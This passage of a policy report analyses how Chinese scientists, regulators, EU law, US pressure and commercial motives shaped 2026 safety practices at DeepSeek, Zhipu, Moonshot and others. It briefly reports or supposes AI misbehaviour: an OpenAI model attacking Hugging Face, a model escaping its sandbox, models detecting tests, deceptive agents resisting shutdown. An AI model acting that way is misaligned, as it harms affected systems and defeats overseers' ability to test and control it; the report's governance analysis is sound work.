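Seed gave a commercial reason for the department, saying that as models improve, safety and alignment determine whether customers can use them at scale. A company can want agents that stay within their permissions even if it doesn't fear extinction. This commercial motive may last longer than enthusiasm for a speech by Xi, but it gives ByteDance less reason to guard against biological weapons, because most of the victims wouldn't be its customers.

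### From scientists' fears to company restraint

Prominent Chinese scientists fear loss of control over AI. Their fear will lead Chinese developers to restrain themselves only if company leaders share it, or have to listen to people who do, and are willing to make sacrifices to act on it.

The starting premise is true of the scientists in the table, but they aren't a random sample, because organisers of safety meetings invite people who worry about safety. Concordia AI describes the two Chinese members of the United Nations panel, Wang Jian and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as oriented towards applications, capacity-building and institutions. A foreigner who met only those two would get a different idea of what Chinese experts care about most.

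There is little evidence that company leaders share the fear. Zhang Peng's signature supports the idea, and ByteDance's email shows that managers at one large company take some of the same dangers seriously, but Wu's speech counts against it. Liang's silence in two interviews is weak evidence either way, especially as DeepSeek later wrote a policy on loss of control. Leaders could also hide their fears from investors, or express fears they don't have in order to please officials.

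The companies don't have to listen to these scientists either. Yao can't withhold a licence from Moonshot, and Xue advises the government but doesn't run any part of it that approves models. Zhou has the strongest formal position of the five, as chair of the TC260 group that drafts AI safety standards. The group's four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state security-testing centre. None of them represents a developer, so the group could put pressure on companies without speaking for them.

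The last premise, that worried leaders will act, fails most clearly at Zhipu. Its chief executive signed a statement about red lines, but the company has never published red lines of its own. Competition is a likely reason. Fear sometimes leads to restraint. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve safeguards. The clearest Chinese examples of restraint, at Zhipu and Moonshot, were responses to hacking ability rather than to the loss of control that worries the scientists.

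### Are the scientists only a face for foreigners?

The opposite claim is that Beijing sends these scientists to conferences to make China look responsible, and that nobody at home listens to them. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. Even if that is right, it is a judgement about officials. The scientists could still be sincere, and their sincerity could be what makes them useful to insincere officials.

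They don't always follow the official line, either. In September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. Yao and Zhang had signed a call for something much stronger than a slowdown, so the government probably didn't choose them only to repeat its message.

Scientists from this circle also work on domestic rules. The China Media Project found that two who had written about international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer contributed to the standards for testing chatbots. It took their involvement as a sign that the standards, which put political content at the top, fairly represent what "AI safety" means in China. Their involvement could instead show how little the scientists achieved. Concordia AI reported that plans for Chinese AI standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks in early 2025, but the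 final chatbot standard requires no questions about them.

Zhou's working group may do better. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, guardrails and a way to grade how mature an organisation's safety work is, but they don't mention loss of control by name. Three months after TC260 published them, a researcher from Zhou's laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" in Shanghai. It looks like the idea started in the laboratory and is becoming a standard, though it could also have started in the committee.

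DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is the best evidence that the scientists matter in China as well as abroad. Its red lines draw on the framework from Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI, as 观察者网 reported. The policy also covers all five subjects of the 2024 Beijing statement, from self-copying to deception. That overlap might come from research that everyone in the field reads, but the policy refers directly to the framework.

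DeepSeek changed the scientists' idea. In Beijing, they had said that no AI system should cross the red lines, whatever other developers had released. Under DeepSeek's tiers, whether a model is checked against the red lines depends on what rivals have published. The company's own committee approves the release, so Zhou has no vote on whether a model has crossed a red line that his laboratory helped define.

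## How the party-state could make companies adopt safety practices

China's safety-minded scientists can't order a company to test or withhold a model, but the party-state (the Communist Party and the government bodies it controls) can put pressure on companies in about a dozen ways. It has used most of them on technology companies. It is not publicly known to have used any of them to make a developer address a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or humans losing control of a model.

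The CAC can refuse to approve a chatbot, and it has used that power to change how models talk about politics. The Jamestown Foundation argues that regulation has made DeepSeek well suited to "public opinion guidance", the party's term for steering what people think. Using the same power to block chatbots that could help someone grow a pathogen would require different tests and staff.

### Filing, standards and courts

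Filing is the most useful existing channel because a company can't legally launch a public chatbot without it. The duty also extends well beyond the big developers. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) say in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies connecting a large model to their products often give too little thought to whether they can launch right away. To use filing against catastrophic risks, the CAC would have to add tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own pass mark, which it could do through a new standard. Covering downloadable model weights would be harder because the rules apply to services.

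TC260 would write the standard. On 20 March 2026 it set up the AI safety working group that Zhou Bowen chairs. According to Concordia AI, a group for emerging technologies had previously handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 published its first such plan in January 2025 to put version 1.0 of the state framework into practice, but by spring 2026 it had not updated the plan for version 2.0.

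The most promising work so far concerns agents. TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of the threats are everyday problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which a developer could turn into a shutdown test. Concordia AI, which has run such tests on a Chinese model, has joined the working group.

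The law firm Morrison Foerster describes TC260's practice guides as implementation guidance, not regulation. A standard for AI agents would start to matter to ByteDance or Moonshot when the CAC asked companies to follow it during filing.

The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding but sets few requirements for AI developers. In October 2025 China revised the law for the first time since 2017 and added an article on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the article makes the state responsible for supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, and improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. Companies can be punished heavily under the law, which was one of those the CAC used to fine the ride-hailing firm Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 for mishandling data. But to apply the new article to frontier safety, the government would need a further regulation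 specifying what developers must test and the consequences of failing.

Courts can change companies' behaviour by deciding who pays for harm. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a copyrighted Japanese superhero. In a later case in Hangzhou, a chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised compensation if it was wrong. The court found for the developer, reasoning that a provider is liable only if it was at fault. Under that approach, the Supreme People's Court could issue guidance that treats failure to test for known dangers as fault, which would give every developer a reason to keep test records.

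Liability is still a weak way to prevent a catastrophe. Victims can sue only after the harm, and they would have to link it to one downloaded copy of a model that a stranger had modified. The damages could also exceed everything the developer owns, and beyond that point the threat of larger damages would not deter it any further.

### Ethics review

Trial measures on AI ethics review come closer than any other rule to imposing a safety procedure on developers. The industry ministry and nine other agencies adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and published them in early April. They build on general measures for science and technology from 2023.

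Chinese rules translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) require any company whose AI research or development may pose ethical risks to set up an ethics committee and give it staff, money and independence. Before a project begins, its leader must submit the plan, the sources of data, the expected users, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The committee must check approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. A company without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre.

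Projects on a special list need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 measures already list algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at stake. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) also mentions systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour or mental states. A frontier model could plausibly fall under the first two categories.

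The committee must consider six subjects, including fairness, privacy and human well-being. Under controllability, it asks whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation, whether the system copes with extreme situations, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. No other binding Chinese rule comes as close to Xi's phrase about human control. A committee could read it as requiring shutdown tests or a stop button. The measures set no pass mark and don't mention weapons. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes the committees' job as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the party-led social order.

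Chatbots could also be exempt from the second review. Under Article 26, as machine-translated in b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), a project doesn't need that review if it already goes through registration, filing or approval and the authorities check its ethics there. If officials treat chatbot filing as such a check, the strongest models could avoid review by outside experts on the basis of a test that doesn't have to include any questions about biological weapons or loss of control.

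How strict the system becomes depends on details that were still missing in spring 2026. CAICT and another state institute planned standards for committees, risk assessment and reviewers' skills. In May, the industry ministry started a pilot in provinces that host national zones for promoting the AI industry. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the reasons for the pilot. The Beijing News reported that, according to the ministry, several cities were taking part by late August.

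### Where DeepSeek's committee came from

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 gives an "AI science and technology ethics committee" the final say over releasing the weights of the company's more capable models. The committee decides whether a model is too good at hacking to be released, and the ethics measures help explain why it is called an ethics committee.

| | The 2023 and 2026 measures | DeepSeek's committee |
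|---|---|---|
| Name | AI science and technology ethics committee | The same |
| Size | At least seven members | At least seven members |
| Officers | A chair and several vice-chairs | A chair and two vice-chairs |
| Members' background | AI technology, applications, ethics and law | Management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams |
| Outsiders | Some members must come from outside the organisation | The company invites outside experts "when necessary" |
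| Main task | Review of risky research and development | Oversight of the risk policy, and approval of weight releases at L2 and L3 |

The shared name and the minimum of seven are unlikely to be a coincidence, because a company designing its own body for release decisions would have little reason to choose either. So a state rule probably shaped the structure of a frontier developer, and this is the clearest such case on record. However, neither Yicai Global nor 刘 reports why DeepSeek set up the committee, so this inference rests on the resemblance.

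It is less certain when DeepSeek set up its committee. The seven-member minimum has applied since December 2023, and AI organisations doing ethically sensitive research already needed a committee then. But Yicai Global calls DeepSeek's committee newly established, which suggests it dates from the 2026 measures. The draft of those measures required committees only "where conditions permit", and the final version dropped that phrase. DeepSeek should have registered the committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it, and that entry would settle the date.

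DeepSeek seems to fall short of the rule on outsiders. Under the measures, outside members can vote but invited advisers can't. The policy summary doesn't mention outside members, so either it omits them or the committee has none. A voting outsider would be the member best placed to oppose a launch, because DeepSeek doesn't pay their salary.

The state also influences only the committee's form. The measures contain nothing like DeepSeek's three tiers, its red lines or its tests without guardrails. Baidu could satisfy the same rule with a committee that reviews chatbots for bias and never discusses pathogens. To use the measures for frontier safety, the industry ministry would have to put frontier models on the list for expert review, close the filing exemption for them, and name the dangers that reviewers must examine.

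### Export controls on models

The Chinese government can use its Export Control Law and a separate catalogue of restricted technologies to stop companies from sending technology abroad. It has used the catalogue on ByteDance, which now builds frontier models. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the company to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a veto over the sale.

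Since June 2026 officials have discussed similar limits for AI models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry leads the talks, which also involve the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. One proposal, from a round table of legal scholars, had no official status. The risk consultancy RANE, summarising a Reuters report of 7 July, adds that the controls could cover both open and closed models, and that officials might make leaks of model technology an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for start-ups.

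The government could close the largest gap in the filing system by requiring an export licence to publish model weights, since publishing them makes them available abroad. The commerce ministry could make a test for dangerous capabilities a condition of the licence. Under such a rule, Zhipu would have needed official permission to release GLM-5.3's weights.

But the reported options, which include offences for leaking technology, suggest that the purpose is to protect a national asset. The talks also began in the same month that the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. A ministry that wants to deny rivals an advantage will block the strongest models and clear the weaker ones, whatever their safeguards. This would reduce misuse abroad as a side effect, since the strongest models are often the most dangerous, but it would not address the risk of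 an AI agent misbehaving inside a Chinese power company.

The talks did not end open releases either. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, five months after the talks began.

### Contracts and state money

The government is a large customer and could refuse to buy from companies that don't adopt safety practices. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems it considered "safe and reliable", all of them Chinese, and new procurement rules steered government bodies towards products on the list. A similar list of AI models could require test results on weapons, hacking and resistance to shutdown. An official from the testing centre is now a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group, so the group has access to people who know how to run such a list.

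Leaving an open model off the list would have less effect than leaving off a chip. A provincial office can download DeepSeek's weights for free, so DeepSeek doesn't necessarily lose a sale if its model isn't listed. The effect would be stronger on Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which sell cloud services to public bodies.

Funding is more flexible. Several Chinese cities issue vouchers that pay for part of an AI company's computing power, and state-backed funds own shares in developers. Officials could reserve some of that computing power for safety tests. This would also address a complaint that Graylin and colleagues heard from their contacts, that chip shortages lead companies to test less thoroughly. Because no developer would have to slow down, this is one of the easier measures for a growth-minded official to approve.

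### Informal pressure

Officials can also influence a company without issuing a rule. The uses in the table are widely reported, but the last column is inference.

| Channel | Basis | A known use | What a frontier-safety use would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party committees | Company law and party rules provide for party organisations in private firms | In 2018, after regulators closed one of ByteDance's apps, its founder promised more party-building and thousands more content reviewers | Committee members who see test results before a release |
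| State shareholdings | Board seats and shareholder agreements | In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a board seat | A director with a say over model releases |
| Summonses | Cybersecurity law and the regulators' own rules | In 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip | Officials who can judge a technical answer |
| Travel limits | Control over passports and exit, and informal advice | In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States | No obvious use |
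| Share listings | Clearance by the securities regulator for listings abroad and in Hong Kong | Zhipu and MiniMax needed it before they listed in January 2026 | A published safety framework as a condition |

The party-state's best missed opportunity came when Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares. The safety frameworks they owed under the Seoul commitments were then eleven months overdue. The securities regulator could have asked for them with little effort when both companies badly wanted its approval, but it evidently didn't insist on them. Its job is to protect investors and the market, not to enforce promises made to foreign governments.

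Travel limits could make safety worse. An engineer who can't go abroad is less likely to sell secrets, but also can't meet British testers to work out why a model escaped its sandbox.

Owning shares in a company doesn't always give the state control of it. Liang Wenfeng, for example, still controls DeepSeek, which is partly state-owned. But an investor on good terms with a ministry may hear about a worrying test result long before the public does.

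These channels leave few traces, so the lack of a known case of their use for safety is weaker evidence than it would be for formal rules. A regulator could have phoned Zhipu in August and asked it to wait. But Beijing was telling the world that it takes loss of control seriously, so it would have had reason to publicize a successful intervention.

### Many agencies and few testers

Responsibility for AI has shifted over time and is now divided among several agencies. When China began to carry out its 2017 national AI plan, the science ministry led and the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC now approves chatbots. The science ministry coordinates AI ethics work overall, while the industry ministry and others implement the rules, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). The commerce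 ministry leads on exports, and the planning agency has ties to CnAISDA. Any of these agencies could act on frontier safety, but each can reasonably assume that another is responsible for it.

Government bodies sometimes duplicate each other's work. In July 2026 a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models, saying existing frameworks weren't good enough. The same ministry's think tank, CAICT, had released a new benchmark five months earlier. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the centre's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, covering 31 risks in five categories. The national chatbot standard has the same number of risks and categories, so the ministry seems to be building a second way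 to measure what the CAC already checks. Meanwhile, CAICT's tests for deception and loss of control still have no published results.

The centre's call for outside help also suggests that expertise within government is limited. There is no public figure for how many Chinese officials could test whether a frontier model would help someone develop a pathogen, but most of the published work comes from laboratories, universities and Concordia AI. Tongji University law scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread. Concordia AI reports that they want a permanent assessment centre run jointly by industry, safety experts and regulators.

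The shortage of evaluators looks solvable, at least in numbers. If the eight developers each release four major models a year, there will be 32 to test. Fangcun AI took about three weeks to run 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model. At that pace, one team could examine 17 models a year, so two teams would be enough. Fangcun's tests didn't cover biology or cyberattacks, but even if adding those tripled the work, six teams could do it. Specialists are harder to find, especially people who know enough about dangerous pathogens to judge a model's answers and whom the state trusts to handle the questions.

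Another complication is that local authorities organise the second ethics review for most companies, and chatbot filings also start at a provincial office. Zhejiang's officials would be judging DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are among the province's most prized companies and which other places would welcome. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Zhipu, which is based in Beijing. An official who delays a launch over a theoretical risk takes the blame for lost investment, while the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to everyone and is hard to prove.

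National officials put growth first too, and their rules tend to soften between draft and final text. In 2023 they narrowed the generative AI rules to services for the public and left out research. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, quoted by Teng (2023), wrote that many of the strictest controls now yielded "significantly" to innovation. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies also softened a rule on AI companions. The draft had required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final rule requires only "necessary intervention measures". The same rule became stricter on children, however, so officials will burden companies to prevent a harm they take seriously.

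A general AI law could settle who is responsible, and scholars have written three competing drafts. But two state media articles that April argued that conditions were "not ripe" for such a law. Geopolitechs likewise says the CAC hasn't hurried to add binding rules since those on generative AI and exerts its influence through TC260.

### Could Beijing move quickly?

The optimistic argument is that the obstacles would matter little once the leadership decided to make companies adopt safety practices. Beijing issued binding rules on generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2020 it halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It also has few companies to regulate, and all of them need its approval for something. A party plenum in July 2024 laid political groundwork by calling for oversight systems to ensure AI safety,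 and Ng points out that the official study guide, which Xi co-edited, urged officials to prevent risks in advance.

Events in early 2026 support this up to a point. OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about it on 5 February. By late March, the national cybersecurity emergency team had also warned about it, and the Ministry of State Security had published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. TC260 drafted a guide to installing and removing the software, and the AI Industry Alliance started testing cloud providers. The response was fast and concerned agents rather than political speech. But the agencies mostly told users how to protect themselves from known security problems, which didn't require finding out what an unreleased model could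 do.

Content control can be fast because of conditions that are missing for catastrophic risks. An official can tell at once whether an answer about Tiananmen breaks the rules. ByteDance could respond to the 2018 crackdown by hiring reviewers, because the work needed more people but little new science. A platform can also correct a mistake by deleting the post. When the risk is a pathogen or a deceptive agent, the official needs a specialist to judge whether the model's output is dangerous, the model may detect that it is being tested, and nobody can recall published weights.

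This reply is convincing for detailed rules, such as a limit on how often an agent may resist shutdown, but much less so for simple ones. Officials don't need a laboratory to make companies wait a month between launching a hosted model and releasing its weights, get an outside test before publication, or report serious incidents. They would have to accept delays to some releases and the loss of some foreign customers.

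Requiring companies to publish safety frameworks would be an easy first step. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that foreign leaders won't believe Li Qiang's speeches while Chinese developers are less open about safety than even xAI, and that a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53 would change this. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Under a Chinese equivalent, officials would first check whether each developer had published a framework, which would be quick for most of the eight developers.

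## What caused the changes in company practice in 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent malicious use of AI, and four weeks later Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3. The timing is weak evidence that the speech influenced Zhipu, because Chinese officials talked about AI safety so often that year that almost any company decision would have followed an official statement fairly closely.

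A company's safety policy can seem to respond to Beijing by coincidence. DeepSeek published its risk policy 139 days after Xi's speech, and 74 of those days fell within 30 days after one of just three official events: the speech, the release of version 3.0 of the state framework on 14 September, and Xi's meeting with Trump on 19 November. A company that picked its date at random from that period would have had a 53% chance of seeming to respond to Beijing within a month.

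Officials and companies can also react to the same event. In July, for example, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments and developers a new reason to worry about agents.

Shared wording can also mislead about what influenced a company's policy. DeepSeek's policy covers a model's "whole life cycle" (全生命周期), according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chinese officials plan a law on the full life cycle of AI. The European Union's code for AI developers also refers to the "entire model lifecycle", so the phrase isn't evidence that DeepSeek drew on one rather than the other.

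### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| June | A US panel approves blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration holds off. Chinese officials discuss export limits on models | |
| July | Xi speaks in Shanghai (17th). British and American testers report that Kimi K3's safeguards don't prevent cyberattack work (23rd) | An OpenAI model attacks Hugging Face. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |
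| August | The EU gains power to fine model developers (2nd) | Zhipu launches GLM-5.3 (14th) and publishes its weights (25th) |
| September | US agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. TC260 issues framework 3.0 (14th) | |
| October | State media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax have cleared export controls | ByteDance sets up a safety department. Moonshot announces a model with less hacking ability (24th) |
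| November | Xi and Trump meet (19th). US House committee chairmen criticise Chinese open models (20th) | OpenAI says it paused some training (18th). Tencent publishes outside tests of Hy4. Concordia AI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (26th). Anthropic announces a delay (30th) |
| December | | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy (3rd) |

The paid assessment of V4 Pro probably began well before November. On 13 August DeepSeek released the version that Concordia tested, and from 14 September it redirected API requests for V4 Pro to another model. Unless DeepSeek kept a private connection open, Concordia must have done its API testing in those 32 days. DeepSeek therefore probably ordered the assessment before TC260 published framework 3.0 and before OpenAI's and Anthropic's November announcements.

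### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders or signals from Beijing | Soon after a rule or instruction | State terms and categories | Many companies together, or those closest to regulators |
| European law | Around 2 August 2026 | Terms from EU law | Companies with the most European business |
| American restrictions and criticism | Soon after an accusation or a bad test | Replies to the specific charge | The companies Americans named |
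| Investors and foreign customers | Before a funding round or sales drive | Assurances and outside audits | Companies raising money or selling abroad |
| Imitation of American laboratories | After an American example | American names and formats | Close competitors of those laboratories |
| More dangerous models | After a jump in capability | The particular danger | The company whose model made the jump |

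### Beijing

A general instruction to publish risk policies should have produced several at about the same time, but only DeepSeek published one. Moonshot weakened a model's hacking ability, while Baidu and MiniMax announced nothing comparable. These differences don't fit a common order, though officials could have spoken privately with individual companies. No such conversations are publicly known.

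Beijing used export controls to intervene in how companies take models abroad. TrustList's *China drafts export limits on 23 AI technologies, models included* describes a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue and already requires exporters to register the listed ones. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), state media said in October that both companies had cleared the controls. An account linked to the state broadcaster added that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

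A developer that expects officials to review its exports has a reason to show that it reviews them itself, and DeepSeek's policy mostly covers when to publish weights. But MiniMax got the same clearance without a published safety framework, so publishing one evidently wasn't required.

An earlier DeepSeek document is a better example of disclosure under Chinese pressure. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek explained how it filters data and warned of "hallucination" and "abuse" while Beijing was tightening oversight. Chinese regulators already cover similar subjects. Large-scale manipulation and self-replicating models, which DeepSeek added in December 2026, are much further from existing regulation.

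Beijing still shaped some of the changes, since DeepSeek's ethics committee resembles the one that state rules require. Developers may also have acted to prepare for the planned AI law, or to establish their own approach before officials wrote one.

### What European law required

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that it covers foreign companies that supply the European market. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Free, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most advanced models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce it, and report serious incidents.

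On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*), so the later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1 but not to V4, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

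It is less clear which Chinese models carry the additional duties. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, applies them to frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters. The Act's own presumption depends instead on the amount of computation used in training, which Chinese companies don't always publish.

Developers can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI rules. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed no Chinese developer among its signatories. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way. Chinese developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. 张 sees a dilemma for them, because working more closely with the EU could bring them into conflict with Chinese limits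 on sending model weights abroad.

The timing only modestly supports this explanation. Twelve days after the fines became possible, Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, but it attributed the delay to the model's hacking ability. DeepSeek published its policy four months after the deadline. The threat of fines was also fairly remote, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism that enforcement was slow and underfunded. But European officials were paying attention to Chinese models. That same month, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reported that the EU planned to test open ones.

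### Whose words did DeepSeek use?

The strongest evidence for European influence is DeepSeek's vocabulary. DeepSeek notes that people call these dangers "systemic risks" or "frontier risks", then uses "systemic risks", the European term, throughout. The EU column below combines the Code with the Commission's list of systemic risks, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). The Shanghai column lists the subjects in version 1.0 of that framework, although DeepSeek drew on version 2.0.

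| Subject | DeepSeek | EU | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | State framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General term | Systemic risks | Systemic risks | Frontier risks | Inherent, application and secondary risks |
| Cyberattacks | One of four domains | Cyber offence | A red-line area | Within application risks |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Not a main category |
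| Manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Not a main category |
| Loss of control | One of four domains | A listed risk | Several red lines | A principle, and an example of secondary risk |
| Limits | Red lines | Criteria each company sets | Red lines and early warnings | No numerical limits |

DeepSeek's four domains match four of the Commission's five, except that DeepSeek omits radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's policy has no equivalent of the fifth, threats to fundamental rights. The state framework, TC260's version 3.0, is the least similar. It uses "systemic" (系统性) in a different sense, for example to describe a fault that spreads through a group of robots.

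Some of DeepSeek's procedures also resemble the Code, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*. Signatories agree to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and to publish summaries of their framework and model reports where necessary. DeepSeek published a policy summary and promised summaries of its test results. The Code also exempts a model from some protections against theft if a more capable one is already available to download. DeepSeek makes a similar comparison in its lowest tier, but uses the result to decide what to publish.

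In substance, DeepSeek's approach is closest to the Shanghai framework, which it cites and from which it took its red lines. Concordia co-wrote that framework, took part in an EU workshop for outside evaluators, and called its report on V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment". DeepSeek could therefore have picked up the European terms from Concordia without worrying about a European fine. It could also have asked Concordia for a report that European officials would recognise.

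### American pressure

DeepSeek had reason to fear American sanctions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel had approved adding it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If so, the decision depended on diplomacy, and a better safety policy would have done little to change it.

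The companies' safety measures also did not answer the main American accusations. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports the charge that Chinese companies extracted information from American models "at an industrial scale" to train their own. Testing a model for biological risks is no defence against that charge. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two House committees called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. DeepSeek's defence of open weights addresses this criticism better, but the company published it only 13 days after the report and had probably started work on it before the report appeared.

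Foreign test results are a more convincing explanation for the changes than other forms of foreign pressure. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed what British and American testers had criticised in Kimi K3 three months earlier. It might have done so anyway, since it could run similar tests itself.

### Money and American examples

DeepSeek was expanding and raising money when it released V4 Pro in August, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that by October it was seeking at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent. An independent assessment ordered that summer could have reassured investors. Fundraising explains the risk policy less well, because the policy appeared two weeks after the names of 31 investors had become public. Zhipu and MiniMax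 had also sold shares in January without publishing the safety frameworks they were supposed to publish, so investors don't always insist on one.

Foreign customers have a more lasting interest in safety. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product software, and 张 cites one company that cut its running costs by about 95% by switching from Claude to DeepSeek. Low prices attracted these customers, but a large manufacturer may also want evidence that an AI agent will stay within its permissions. ByteDance's Seed unit gave a similar reason for its new safety department.

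Chinese companies took many of the formats from American companies. Tencent's 81-page system card for Hy4 resembles the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks in a system card, so at least some of the evaluators' findings are public. Zhipu's arrangement with vetted security partners resembles the way American companies restrict access to their best hacking models.

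American system cards and safety frameworks had existed for years, so imitation doesn't explain why Chinese companies adopted these practices in 2026. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November it had paused internal training to meet safety standards. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have copied that more expensive step.

### More dangerous models

This explanation fits Zhipu best. The company acted when GLM-5.3's hacking scores jumped and cited that ability as its reason. Moonshot also addressed a specific danger, and its model had been the strongest open one in the July tests. Both companies stood to gain from drawing attention to a powerful model, so they had a motive to give these explanations, but the test scores support them.

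DeepSeek gave a similar reason in its policy, citing rapid gains in capability and growing research on severe risks. Yet Concordia AI found that the dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek's V4 Pro were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. If such capabilities alone explained the policies, a developer with a stronger open model should have written the most detailed one. DeepSeek may have had a stronger model in development, but there is no public evidence of one.

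### Causes that worked together

Their models' growing hacking ability best explains what Zhipu and Moonshot did between August and October, and neither company needed an order from Beijing to do it. Zhipu based its partner programme on American practice, and foreign tests probably made it harder for Moonshot to ignore the problem.

DeepSeek's policy probably had several causes. Its red lines came from Chinese scientists, its committee from state rules, and much of its vocabulary from European law, possibly through Concordia. Investors and customers gave the company a commercial reason to look responsible. Beijing's warnings may have made it easier for a Chinese company to discuss loss of control, which is a weaker influence than making DeepSeek act. The threat of American sanctions was the least important cause.

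### Evidence that could change this judgement

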